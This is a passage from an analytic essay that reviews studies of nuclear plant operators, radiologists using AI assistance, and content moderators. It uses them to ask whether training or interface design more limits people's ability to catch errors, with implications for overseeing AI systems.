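The training column also leaves out a large effect, because Xing and colleagues treat familiarity with a situation as a separate factor. In records from German nuclear plants, maintenance workers made errors about once in 10,000 attempts at simple tasks they did often, and about once in three attempts at tasks they did extremely rarely. Some of that difference is surely practised skill. Comparing 15 with 5 is therefore a poor way to decide whether skill or the interface matters more, because the classification excludes the largest effects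 of both from the columns named for them.

Experts expected poor training to do much more harm than the measurements show, roughly 7 to 10 times as much for decisions. If the measured range for understanding is right, poor training would raise SPAR-H's base rate for diagnosis from 1% to between 1.5% and 3%, far below the 10% that the method assigns. But the measurements may be too low. Xing and colleagues found few studies of training, perhaps because most nuclear plants have formal programmes that ensure operators get enough. "Poor training" in such a plant may mean a late refresher course, whereas SPAR-H's "low" level can mean an operator who started last month.

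### Better displays

The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway, has tested many control-room designs with professional operators. In one experiment, Eitrheim and colleagues gave nuclear operators short tasks on two kinds of display. The conventional display showed parameters as numbers, and the newer one also plotted their trends and normal ranges. Xing and colleagues report that when operators checked the values of several parameters, their average error rate was 0.20 with the conventional display and 0.11 with the newer one.

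The newer display removed almost half of the errors, although the operators' training was the same for both displays and both showed the relevant values. Professional skill evidently wasn't enough to make up for the conventional display's design, since these operators still got one check in five wrong with it. But the tasks tested only whether operators could read the displays. In a real emergency, a crew also has to work out what the readings mean, but it has several people and an alarm system to catch a misread value.

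Changing a display can help in one emergency and make little difference in another. Converse compared paper procedures with a computerised version, using eight teams of two licensed operators on a reactor simulator. In a loss-of-coolant accident, teams made an average of 18.75 errors with paper and 4 with the computer. When a tube ruptured in a steam generator, they averaged 13 with paper and 12.75 with the computer. The computerised procedures would have looked more effective if the study had used only the first accident. Xing and colleagues say it was unclear why the results differed so much.

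Displays can also make automation easier to check. Trapsilawati and colleagues studied air traffic controllers who resolved conflicts between aircraft with help from an automated adviser that was 80% reliable. Controllers resolved 6% of conflicts incorrectly when they had a display of the vertical situation, which made the adviser's suggestions easier to understand, and 11% when they didn't. Their average time also fell from 7.8 seconds to 5.4 with the display. This is one of the few results in the collection from a task that resembles AI oversight, since the controllers had to judge advice that was often right but sometimes wrong.

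Halden's own work on transparent automation has been less encouraging. Its researchers reviewed two decades of simulator studies and found that showing crews more about what the automation was doing helped them in some scenarios and hindered them in others. Most of the experiments varied several things at once, so it was hard to isolate the effect of transparency.

How many panels the evidence is spread across may matter as much as how well each panel is designed. In one study that Xing and colleagues cite, experts estimated how often operators would fail at tasks performed at control stations outside the main control room. With badly designed panels, they put the failure rate at 86% if the operator had to use too many panels and 12% if one or two were enough. With well-designed panels, the figures were 26% and 4%. By these estimates, needing only one or two panels cuts failures about sevenfold,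 while improving the design of each panel cuts them about threefold. The percentages are guesses by experts who seem to have overestimated the effect of training, so the ratios are more useful.

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design to help operators understand faults as well as detect them. The designer works out which physical relations must hold when the plant is working properly and draws them so that a violation is easy to see. For example, if more water flows into a tank than out, the level has to rise. A display could show the two flows and the change in level on linked bars, so that a leak would break the expected pattern. A conventional panel may show the same three numbers but leave the operator to do the sum.

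Such a display could help most with a fault that no procedure covers. Bainbridge's worry that very clear displays could weaken operators' knowledge of the process is a reason to test the approach over months of use, since a single session couldn't show such a decline.

### When the instruments are wrong

The International HRA Empirical Study, which compared methods of human reliability analysis with how real crews performed on a simulator, included a scenario that was particularly hard to interpret. A reactor had lost the normal supply of water to its steam generators, which remove heat from the core. One pump was still running, so the crews lowered the pressure in the steam generators to let the pump refill them. But the pump was faulty, and the steam generators emptied before the pressure was low enough.

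Under their procedures, the crews had to start an emergency method of cooling called feed-and-bleed once the water level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%. Two of the level indicators had stuck, at 16% and 14%, so the displayed levels could never meet the condition, however little water was left. Seven of the ten crews failed to start feed-and-bleed when they should have.

All ten crews faced the same scenario, and three succeeded. Those three may have been more skilled, but a single success or failure per crew isn't enough to show it. If all ten were equally skilled and each had a 70% chance of failing, seven failures and three successes would be the most likely outcome. To separate differences in skill from luck, researchers would have to give each crew several comparable scenarios. The study does show that a licence and extensive training don't guarantee that a crew will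 succeed when the instruments are wrong.

The result is also a rough check on SPAR-H, which puts the chance of misdiagnosis at 50% for a misleading interface alone. The crews were also busy with the pressure, which should have raised that chance. With only ten crews, the 95% confidence interval around the observed 70% runs from about 35% to 93%, so the study is compatible with SPAR-H's figure and many others.

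Misleading information can be worse than none. Sarter and colleagues studied pilots handling aircraft icing in a simulator under time pressure. The pilots failed to prevent a stall 7.9% of the time with an accurate status display, 20.6% of the time with no status display, and 73.6% of the time with an unreliable display, on which about 30% of the information was inaccurate.

How obvious an error is probably matters a great deal, because a crew can't use its skill at checking instruments if nothing prompts it to check. For another NRC project, six experts estimated that a licensed crew would fail to consult a second source of information 1.2% of the time if the main source was obviously wrong, and 32% of the time if it was wrong but not obviously so.

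The best-known real example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. An indicator in the control room showed that a relief valve had closed when it had stuck open. The indicator displayed the position the control system had demanded, not the valve's actual position. Whaley and colleagues point out that the operators had many hours and still made mistakes, so extra time doesn't necessarily correct a mistaken understanding of the plant's condition.

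### What training adds

Operators can sometimes use their knowledge to make up for bad materials. Preischl and Hellmich found a German plant whose written procedure for testing the emergency water supply listed some steps in the wrong order. Operators worked out the right order from their professional knowledge and made only one error in about 1,200 tests. Their knowledge was enough because the test was familiar and they could tell the procedure was wrong.

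Training seems to help most with faults that people haven't met before. Goodstein trained chemical plant operators to diagnose faults in three ways. One group got no explanation of the plant, a second got a simplified account of how it worked, and a third got the same account and also practised using diagnostic rules. The table shows the average number of faults that each group diagnosed correctly:

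| Training | Faults seen in practice | New faults |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 7.7 | 2.5 |
| Account of the plant | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Account and practice with rules | 7.6 | 5.5 |

Neither kind of instruction improved the diagnosis of familiar faults, so a test containing only those faults would have shown no benefit. With new faults, practice with the rules more than doubled the number of correct diagnoses. An explanation of how the plant worked helped much less on its own, so understanding a system in principle may not be enough to diagnose its faults.

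Skills that operators don't use can fade within months. Ha and Seong trained 15 graduate students with a background in nuclear engineering on 14 tasks in three simulated accidents. For a ruptured steam generator tube, the students missed 45% of the signs before training, 14% after it, and 28% six months later. Retraining reduced this to 4%. For a break in a steam line, they missed 44% before training, 10% after it, and 35% six months later. Licensed operators who use related skills every day may retain more than these students did. Even so, a test on the last day of the course would have greatly overstated how well the students could do six months later.

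### Which steps each factor limits

In control rooms, interface design seems to limit what operators notice more than skill does. Experienced operators still misread a fifth of checks on a conventional display, and displaying the same values differently removed almost half of those errors. Training also matters, as the students' results show, but licensed operators have already gained most of the benefit it can offer.

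Whether training or the interface limits a crew's understanding depends on whether the instrument readings are complete and accurate. If they are, training is probably the limit when the fault is new. If readings are missing or false, the interface limits almost everyone, and better training may only help crews suspect the instruments sooner. Trained crews also seem to have the most trouble with understanding. In the NRC's records of simulator training, crews facing anomalous scenarios performed unsatisfactorily in 8 of 69 diagnoses but in only 1 of 92 decisions.

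Deciding may look easy partly because nuclear plants have written procedures for so many situations, so crews can often look up what to do once they know what is happening. In the feed-and-bleed scenario, the decision rule was clear, and the crews failed because the levels on their displays didn't match those in the steam generators. Judgement presumably matters more where no procedure exists, but there is little control-room data on this.

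How well operators carry out actions depends on both their skill and the interface. They make more slips when similar controls are side by side, and far more errors in tasks they rarely perform. Measured error rates vary more with the interface, reaching up to 15 times the normal rate, though unfamiliar tasks probably account for some of the highest figures.

These conclusions may not apply well to AI, because nuclear plants have already done much to improve both operator skill and interface design. Their operators are licensed and train regularly on simulators, and specialists review control-room displays before use. Someone who oversees an AI system may have no training in oversight and may use an interface that the developer recently changed. Skill and interface quality probably vary much more in AI oversight than in nuclear plants, so improving either could help more than these studies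 suggest.

A plant also obeys fixed physical laws, so an operator who doubts a level gauge can compare it with the flow of water in and out. No such law ties an AI agent's summary to the work it did, so the overseer needs an independent way to check it. The stuck level indicators are perhaps the closest parallel to a misleading summary in the nuclear studies, since they looked normal and the crews' procedure relied on them.

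The faults also differ. Nuclear engineers have spent decades listing the ways a plant can fail and drilling crews on them, while an updated AI model may fail in ways its overseers have never seen. The overseers would then be in the same position as Goodstein's operators when those operators faced new faults, which is where training made the biggest difference. But Goodstein's operators practised rules for a plant that stayed the same, and it isn't clear how long comparable rules would remain useful for an AI system.

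SPAR-H's base error rate for diagnosis assumes that a whole crew has about half an hour to work on one event. Many overseers of AI work alone and have far less time for each output, or supervise several agents at once. Halden researchers tested a similar situation by having nine three-person crews run either one simulated reactor or two with the help of automation. On a 100-point scale, the crews' average score in easy scenarios fell from 82.5 with one reactor to 75.5 with two. In difficult scenarios it fell from 66.2 to 45.7, which the researchers considered unacceptable. An organisation that judged such an arrangement only by its results in easy conditions would probably conclude that it worked.

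Risk analysts are cautious about applying these numbers to other settings. The NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to review earlier studies because it needed error data from fully digital control rooms, even though those rooms resemble conventional ones far more than an AI agent's chat window does.

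## What does radiology show?

Radiology resembles the oversight of AI more closely than running a reactor does. A radiologist mostly works alone, judges one image after another and has a few minutes for each. Many now read images with AI software that is usually right, and researchers can plant wrong AI results to see which radiologists catch them. Disease in an image corresponds to a fault in an AI's output. Radiologists call the hit rate "sensitivity", which means something else in signal detection theory, so the figures here are hit rates and false-alarm rates.

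### How much radiologists differ

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays for 15 conditions. Without AI, hit rates among radiologists ranged from 20% to 93%, and false-alarm rates from about 1% to 18.5%. The extremes are partly due to chance, since each radiologist saw only 60 patients. The middle half of the hit rates still spanned 15 percentage points, which is a lot for people in the same profession using the same screen.

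Readers disagree about mammograms too. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (2026) covered over 400,000 women in the English screening programme, where two readers decide independently whether to recall each woman for more tests. Pairs of readers agreed less often about women who had cancer than about women who didn't. They also agreed less often when one or both recalled a lot of women, apparently because these readers recalled different extra women. This suggests that readers differ in which mammograms they find suspicious, as well as in how readily they recall women. If they differed only in how readily they recall, the reader who recalled more women would recall everyone the other reader did, plus some more.

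A second reader can catch cancers that the first one missed. In a Danish study of about 258,000 mammograms, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first reader caught 63.7% of cancers. Adding a second reader, and someone to settle disagreements, raised this to 73.9% without better training or displays, while the false-alarm rate stayed at about 2%.

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) separates radiologists' skill from their readiness to diagnose, using ordinary hospital records of pneumonia diagnoses from chest X-rays. The method requires hospitals that assign patients to radiologists more or less at random, so that each radiologist sees a similar mix. It also requires a count of missed cases, which came from patients who left without a diagnosis and soon turned out to have pneumonia.

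Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia. The first diagnoses 120 patients and misses 10 real cases. The second diagnoses 150 and misses 20. If they were equally skilled, the one who diagnosed more people would miss fewer cases, so the second must be worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Chan and colleagues found this pattern in the real records and attributed a substantial share of the variation in diagnoses to skill. A radiologist's criterion can also depend partly on their skill. A missed pneumonia is usually worse than a needless prescription, so less skilled radiologists may have good reason to diagnose more readily.

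Practice presumably explains some of these differences, but it is hard to say how much. Chen, Gale and colleagues (2011), in *Cross-Atlantic differences in reading the same breast screening cases*, note that American screening radiologists typically read fewer mammograms a year than British ones and recall more women. Less practice could explain the extra recalls, but so could fear of lawsuits. Clinics may also send more work to their best readers, in which case high volume would be a result of skill as well as a cause of it.

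Specialist training has a similar problem, since the people who seek it out may already be better at reading images. *The influence of breast density and key demographics of radiographers* lists fellowship training (specialist training after qualification) and workload among the strong influences on accuracy. It also notes that reading many images quickly can cause fatigue and eye strain, so a higher workload isn't always better. According to *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, few studies had analysed several aspects of experience together, which makes it difficult to attribute accuracy to any one of them.

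### Why radiologists miss rare cancers

A skilled radiologist with a good image may still miss a cancer because cancers are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Half showed cancer, but the researchers added them slowly enough that the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Fourteen specialists, with 5 to 30 years of experience, read them as part of their daily work, and none reported noticing that a case didn't belong. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the specialists read all 100 in a session of about three hours, in which half the cases had cancer.

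The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the test session. All six readers found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other 8, so the images contained evidence that the radiologists were able to recognise.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, made a similar comparison in Sweden. They took mammograms that radiologists had originally read in routine screening and had them read again in a set where half the women had cancer, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. The last two columns of the table follow from the rates in each study:

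| Study and setting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, clinic | 70% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Evans and colleagues, half with cancer | 88% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, original reading | 61% | 2% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, half with cancer | 81% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, half with cancer, with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

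In both studies, radiologists flagged cases much less readily when cancer was rare. Their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue rose in one study and fell in the other, but the American study included only 50 cancers, so the change it found could easily be due to chance. Earlier laboratory work by Gur and colleagues, which Evans and colleagues cite, found that prevalence didn't change the area under the ROC curve, a measure of this ability. Rarity therefore seems mainly to affect the criterion, meaning how much evidence radiologists need before they flag a case.

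In both studies, the test sessions differed from the clinic in more than prevalence. The radiologists knew they were in an experiment and that no patient would suffer from a mistake. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful in the test sessions, which would make the higher miss rate in the clinic harder to explain without prevalence. But people may also try harder when they know someone is scoring them. An experiment that changed only prevalence would be nearly impossible, because clinicians would notice at once if a tenth of their screening patients had cancer.

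If an AI system's serious mistakes are about as rare, training reviewers further to recognise them might not help much. The organisation may need to change what reviewers expect, or the consequences they face for raising a false alarm.

AI also changed the radiologists' criterion in the Swedish study. With AI, they raised far fewer false alarms but caught fewer cancers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless recall, although the higher d′ suggests that AI helped them distinguish women with cancer from those without.

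### When the AI is wrong

Wrong advice can cause readers to miss cancers they would otherwise find. In an older study by Alberdi and colleagues, readers examined mammograms in which detection software had failed to mark a cancer. They identified the cancer in 21% of the readings made with the software and 46% of those made without it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether experience protects against this bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

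| Experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI was right, so a test with only correct advice would have shown little effect of experience. When the AI was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones but still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The 11 inexperienced readers had an average of five months' experience, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

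Experienced readers may have done better because they followed the AI less or because their own judgement was better. A rough model can separate the two explanations if we assume that readers copied the AI on some share of cases and used their own judgement on the rest, and that the mammograms with right and wrong advice were equally difficult. The copying rate is then the difference between the two columns, which is 60% for the inexperienced readers and 37% for the very experienced. When they used their own judgement, the inexperienced readers would have been right 49% of the time and the very experienced 72%.

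In this model, giving inexperienced readers the experts' judgement would raise their score from 20% to 29% when the AI's advice is wrong. Giving them the experts' lower copying rate instead would raise it to 31%, and making both changes would raise it to 45.5%, the experts' score. Real readers don't copy at random and are probably more likely to follow the AI when they are unsure, but the calculation suggests that independence and domain skill both matter and that each helps more when combined with the other.

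The experiment included no unaided readings, so the drop from the first column to the second can't be attributed to wrong advice alone. Correct advice must have raised some of the scores in the first column. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out, the AI was also simulated, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI rather than to a product they use every day.

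A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), compared the same nine readers with and without AI as they looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries of the brain) on 20 scans. Some harmless variations in the arteries had false AI marks. In 30 readings of these variations, inexperienced readers rated them as unremarkable 19 times without AI, but only 7 times with the false marks. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

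False marks had no visible effect on these experts, although wrong scores misled the experts reading mammograms. The difference may be chance, since there were only 30 readings per group, but the displays also differed. A mark on an artery shows the reader where to look, and an expert who looks there can recognize a normal variation, whereas a BI-RADS category alone gives the reader nothing in particular to check.

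In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they changed their answers after seeing AI output. They changed ratings sometimes because the output showed them something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI. A programmer who feels surer of some code after an AI reviewer approves it may likewise have learned nothing new about the code.

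### Who gains from AI help

Yu and colleagues found no sign in their data that AI helped weaker radiologists most. If it did, skill would matter less once everyone had the tool. They measured each radiologist's error as the distance between the probability of disease the radiologist gave and the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the gain from AI as the reduction in this error.

Radiologists varied in how much they gained from AI assistance. After a correction for chance, the half who gained more improved by an average of 0.47 points, while the other half got worse by an average of 0.36. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which half a radiologist would be in. When the researchers used all three to sort radiologists into likely high and low gainers, the predicted high gainers improved by an average of 0.07 points and the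 predicted low gainers by 0.09. The confidence intervals are wide enough that experience could still have a modest effect.

Radiologists' skill at reading without AI didn't predict how much they gained from it either. Yu and colleagues measured unaided skill on one set of patients and the gain on another. When they used the same patients for both, a strong but spurious relationship appeared. A radiologist who happens to make unusually many mistakes without AI will probably do better on the same patients next time, with or without help, and a naive comparison attributes that improvement to the AI. Studies that find large benefits for novices are worth checking for this mistake.

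Readers who performed better without AI generally still performed better with it. A 2026 meta-analysis of bone fractures, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, similarly found that junior clinicians with AI were less accurate than senior ones with AI after adjusting for the type of scan, though seniority had no significant effect before the adjustment. Some small studies, such as *The virtual reference radiologist* (2024), found larger gains for less experienced readers, but the overall improvement in that study, from 75.4% to 78.3% correct, wasn't statistically significant.

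The quality of the AI's advice mattered more than the radiologist's background. When the AI was within 20 points of the right answer, it reduced radiologists' errors by about 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, it increased them by almost 17 points. The AI was off by that much in only a few hundred of more than 170,000 readings.

These results can be reconciled with the mammography experiment, in which experience helped a lot. That experiment looked separately at the cases where the AI was wrong, whereas Yu and colleagues averaged over all cases, most of which had fairly accurate advice. Experts might gain less from good advice and lose less from bad advice, leaving an average gain much like everyone else's. The groups also differed, since half of the chest radiologists had more than six years of experience and few can have been as new as the mammography readers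 with five months of experience. For oversight, how people respond to wrong advice is the more relevant measure.

### Why accurate advice didn't help

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, revised from a 2023 working paper) investigates why radiologists gain so little from a good AI. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. They used the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer, since many chest conditions have no definitive test. Yu and colleagues analysed data from the same experiment, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

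The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It had an area under the curve of 0.85, and an ideal reader who combined its predictions with a radiologist's would have reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' answers about 18% closer to them but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%.

Two mistakes seem to explain this. The first can be written as a rule for how a radiologist updates:

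log odds of disease after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Evidence from the AI here means the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the AI's prediction if the disease is present divided by its probability if the disease is absent. For an ideal reader, b (the weight on the AI's evidence) and d (the weight on the reader's own evidence) both equal 1. Radiologists' b was smaller than their d, so they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

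The other mistake is treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence when it is based on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and thinks disease is as likely as not. The AI's prediction, taken alone, favours disease by 4 to 1. But it is based mostly on the same shadow, so for someone who has already seen the shadow, the prediction favours disease by only 1.5 to 1, and the right probability is 60%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent would go to 80%. Even with b at 0.5, they would go to 67%, which is still too high. If the prediction were based on something the radiologist hadn't seen, 80% would be right and 67% would be too low.

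Ignoring the overlap can make decisions worse, but giving the AI too little weight can't do so by itself, because the radiologist still moves part of the way towards the right answer. In the experiment, the AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and when the radiologist was unsure. It made decisions worse when its prediction was uncertain, or when the radiologist had been confident, without AI, that the condition was absent. The benefits and harms roughly cancelled out.

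The AI's predictions raised the ceiling described earlier, which is what an ideal reader could achieve, but real readers failed to make use of them. More practice with AI tools doesn't look like an easy remedy. About 60% of the radiologists had used such tools before, and Yu and colleagues found no benefit from this. Everyone also saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions, but looking at examples is a weak form of training. Neither paper tested repeated practice with feedback on when the AI had been right.

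The display may also have been at fault. It gave the radiologists a probability for each condition without showing which part of the X-ray the probability was based on, so they had little way of telling whether the AI had detected something they had missed. The same problem arises when one AI model reviews another's work and a person sees both the work and the review. Two models that agree may have made the same mistake for the same reason, and a person who treats their outputs as independent evidence will be too confident.

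Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes. The AI in the experiment dates from 2019, so the exact size of its lead over radiologists is out of date. With a more accurate system, giving the AI too little weight would do more harm.

### Keeping a record and drawing a box

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) came closest to a pure test of the interface. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan for possible lung cancer. They had no AI in the first session, and in the other three they saw the same fake AI results, which were wrong for 12 patients. The researchers varied whether they told radiologists that the AI's result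 would stay in the patient's file, and whether a box marked the area that the AI called abnormal.

| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Needless follow-ups when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI on record, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI not on record, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI on record, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results caused far more errors than either change to the presentation prevented. Adding the box to the same AI removed about two-fifths of the extra misses, but radiologists still missed about eight times as many of these cancers as they had without AI. The box had no statistically significant effect on needless follow-ups. Leaving the AI result out of the record led to a statistically significant reduction in needless follow-ups, but not in misses.

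The sample is very small. One of the six radiologists saw through the cover story and was excluded, and the AI wrongly classified only four patients as normal. The other five radiologists therefore made 20 readings of these patients in each condition, so the difference between 33.0% and 20.7% amounts to two or three readings.

The benefit of the box is also hard to interpret, because boxes appeared only where the AI reported something abnormal, and these four X-rays had none. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, which they could then put into the images the AI had called normal. If they are right, that would be a good reason to highlight likely faults in code review, even when the highlighting is incomplete. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen every X-ray three times, so practice or growing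 distrust of the AI might explain the benefit.

The record is part of the interface only in a loose sense, because it affects the radiologist's legal risk rather than what appears on the X-ray. A lawyer could later find that the AI had flagged a concern and the radiologist had dismissed it.

### The Swedish screening trial

Most of these experiments used small sets of old images, and several used fake AI. A randomised trial in Sweden tested real AI in a working screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its full results for about 106,000 women who joined in 2021 and 2022. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. For the others, AI sent low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

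| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Trained radiologists read the mammograms in both groups, so differences in training probably don't explain the higher hit rate. The tool and the workflow changed, and the radiologists found more cancers without raising more false alarms. Their reading workload also fell, by 44% in interim results reported by ecancer.

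The rise in the hit rate probably overstates the benefit of AI. It implies that screening caught about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4. Cancers that appeared between screenings fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, and the confidence interval for that change runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Because the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Many of the extra cancers found with AI would therefore probably have surfaced more than two years later, or never. Finding such cancers early is valuable only if they are dangerous. The AI group had fewer invasive and large cancers between screenings, which is encouraging, but the researchers report these counts only descriptively.

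The trial changed several things at once, so its results don't show which of them helped. The marks may have drawn attention to cancers that radiologists would have overlooked. Sorting mammograms by risk may have helped as much. A radiologist who knows that a mammogram is in the high-risk group has reason to expect cancer, which could offset some of the tendency to miss rare targets. Sorting also assigns the second reader to the mammograms where a second reading is most useful.

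Radiologists can also read the images before they see the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes an earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement outperformed conventional reading. It prevents a wrong AI result from swaying the first two readings, and neither radiologist has to mentally combine the AI's prediction with their own.

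These trials measured how well radiologists and AI found cancer together, not how well radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. If the AI was good enough, a programme could get better at finding cancer while its radiologists got worse at catching those mistakes. The Swedish results also depend on readers who could already interpret a mammogram, so they don't show how well the same workflow would perform with the beginners from the BI-RADS experiment.

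## What does content moderation show?

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. A biopsy or a later scan can usually show whether a radiologist was right, but sometimes a moderator's decision can be checked only against the rules themselves. Moderators can therefore fail because a rule is unclear, a problem that matters much less in radiology or a control room.

In other ways the job is quite like overseeing AI. A classifier (software that sorts posts into categories) often screens posts first and passes some to people, who may have seconds or a few minutes to review each one. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review (Social Media Today, 2026).

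Platforms mostly do not allow frontline moderators to use discretion. *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small language model for labelling content, explains that policy teams write rules as black-and-white codes so that different reviewers will reach the same decision. The rules often specify when to escalate a hard case. One set of guidelines for Facebook moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages.

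### When the rule is the limit

Suppose a moderator reviews 1,000 posts, of which 50 clearly break a rule against hate speech, 900 clearly don't, and 50 are borderline. The moderator reads the rule narrowly and leaves all the borderline posts up. If the platform later decides that these posts do break the rule, the moderator's hit rate is 50%, with no false alarms. One more sentence in the policy could have raised the hit rate to 100%. A course on spotting hateful language or a better screen would not have helped, because the moderator understood every post. Judged by the hit and false alarm rates alone, however, the moderator looks too reluctant to flag posts.

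Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, measured how much written guidance matters. They randomly divided 60 annotators (people who label data) into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Only the instructions differed:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
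| Use your own judgement | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the first group, chance agreement is about 67%, so the observed agreement of 74% is only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

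In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) asked 56 people about 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis. About half the participants saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet. The definition didn't consistently improve agreement, which was very low in both groups (between 0.18 and 0.29 on a scale similar to kappa). But participants who saw it wanted to ban 33% of tweets, compared with 18% among those who didn't. A vague rule can apparently make people readier to act without making them more consistent.

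If two moderators give opposite answers about a post, at least one must be wrong by any single standard, so low agreement limits accuracy. Moderators who agree can still be wrong, since detailed guidelines could lead everyone to the same mistake.

It seems better to treat the policy as separate from the interface, even though moderators read it on a screen, because a designer can make a vague rule easier to find but can't decide what it means. The two still affect each other. Röttger and colleagues point out that long guidelines may require extra training, and that annotators need enough time and a well-designed interface to look things up. Making a rule clearer by adding 50 pages may therefore make skill and the interface matter more.

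Neither experiment trained anyone or gave feedback on mistakes, so they don't show how much practice would add once the rules were clear.

### Experts, crowds and language models

Experts also disagree when the question is vague. Before their survey, Ross and colleagues labelled tweets themselves. All six annotators were researchers who knew the usual definitions of hate speech, but their agreement was only 0.38. That is higher than the public's, though the two groups labelled different numbers of tweets, and well below the 0.66 that the measure's inventor recommends as a minimum even when some uncertainty is acceptable. Röttger's annotators agreed far more with detailed guidelines, so written rules may have helped more than expertise.

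Comparing experts with crowd workers is also difficult because the two groups can differ in their beliefs as well as their knowledge. In an early study, published in 2016 under the surname Waseem, Zeerak Talat recruited feminist activists and crowd workers to label hate speech. An activist may recognise a sexist phrase that a crowd worker doesn't know, which is domain skill. She may also judge a phrase they both understand more harshly. Only the first difference is a reason to train the crowd worker, unless the platform has decided that the activist's standard is the right one. Röttger and colleagues cite similar differences between other groups. For example, annotators who aren't Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

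People who share a detailed standard can agree closely. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers labelled posts from the social network Bluesky according to its policy labels, and reached a kappa of 0.81. They then compared their judgements with Bluesky's own moderation, which combines people and AI:

| Posts | Share the researchers judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 2.7% |
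| Labelled by Bluesky's moderation | 83.7% |
| Similar to labelled posts, but without a label | 34.6% |

Bluesky apparently missed many harmful posts that resembled ones it had caught. But the researchers had to decide for themselves how to apply Bluesky's labels, so they may have counted some posts as missed because they read the policy differently than Bluesky did.

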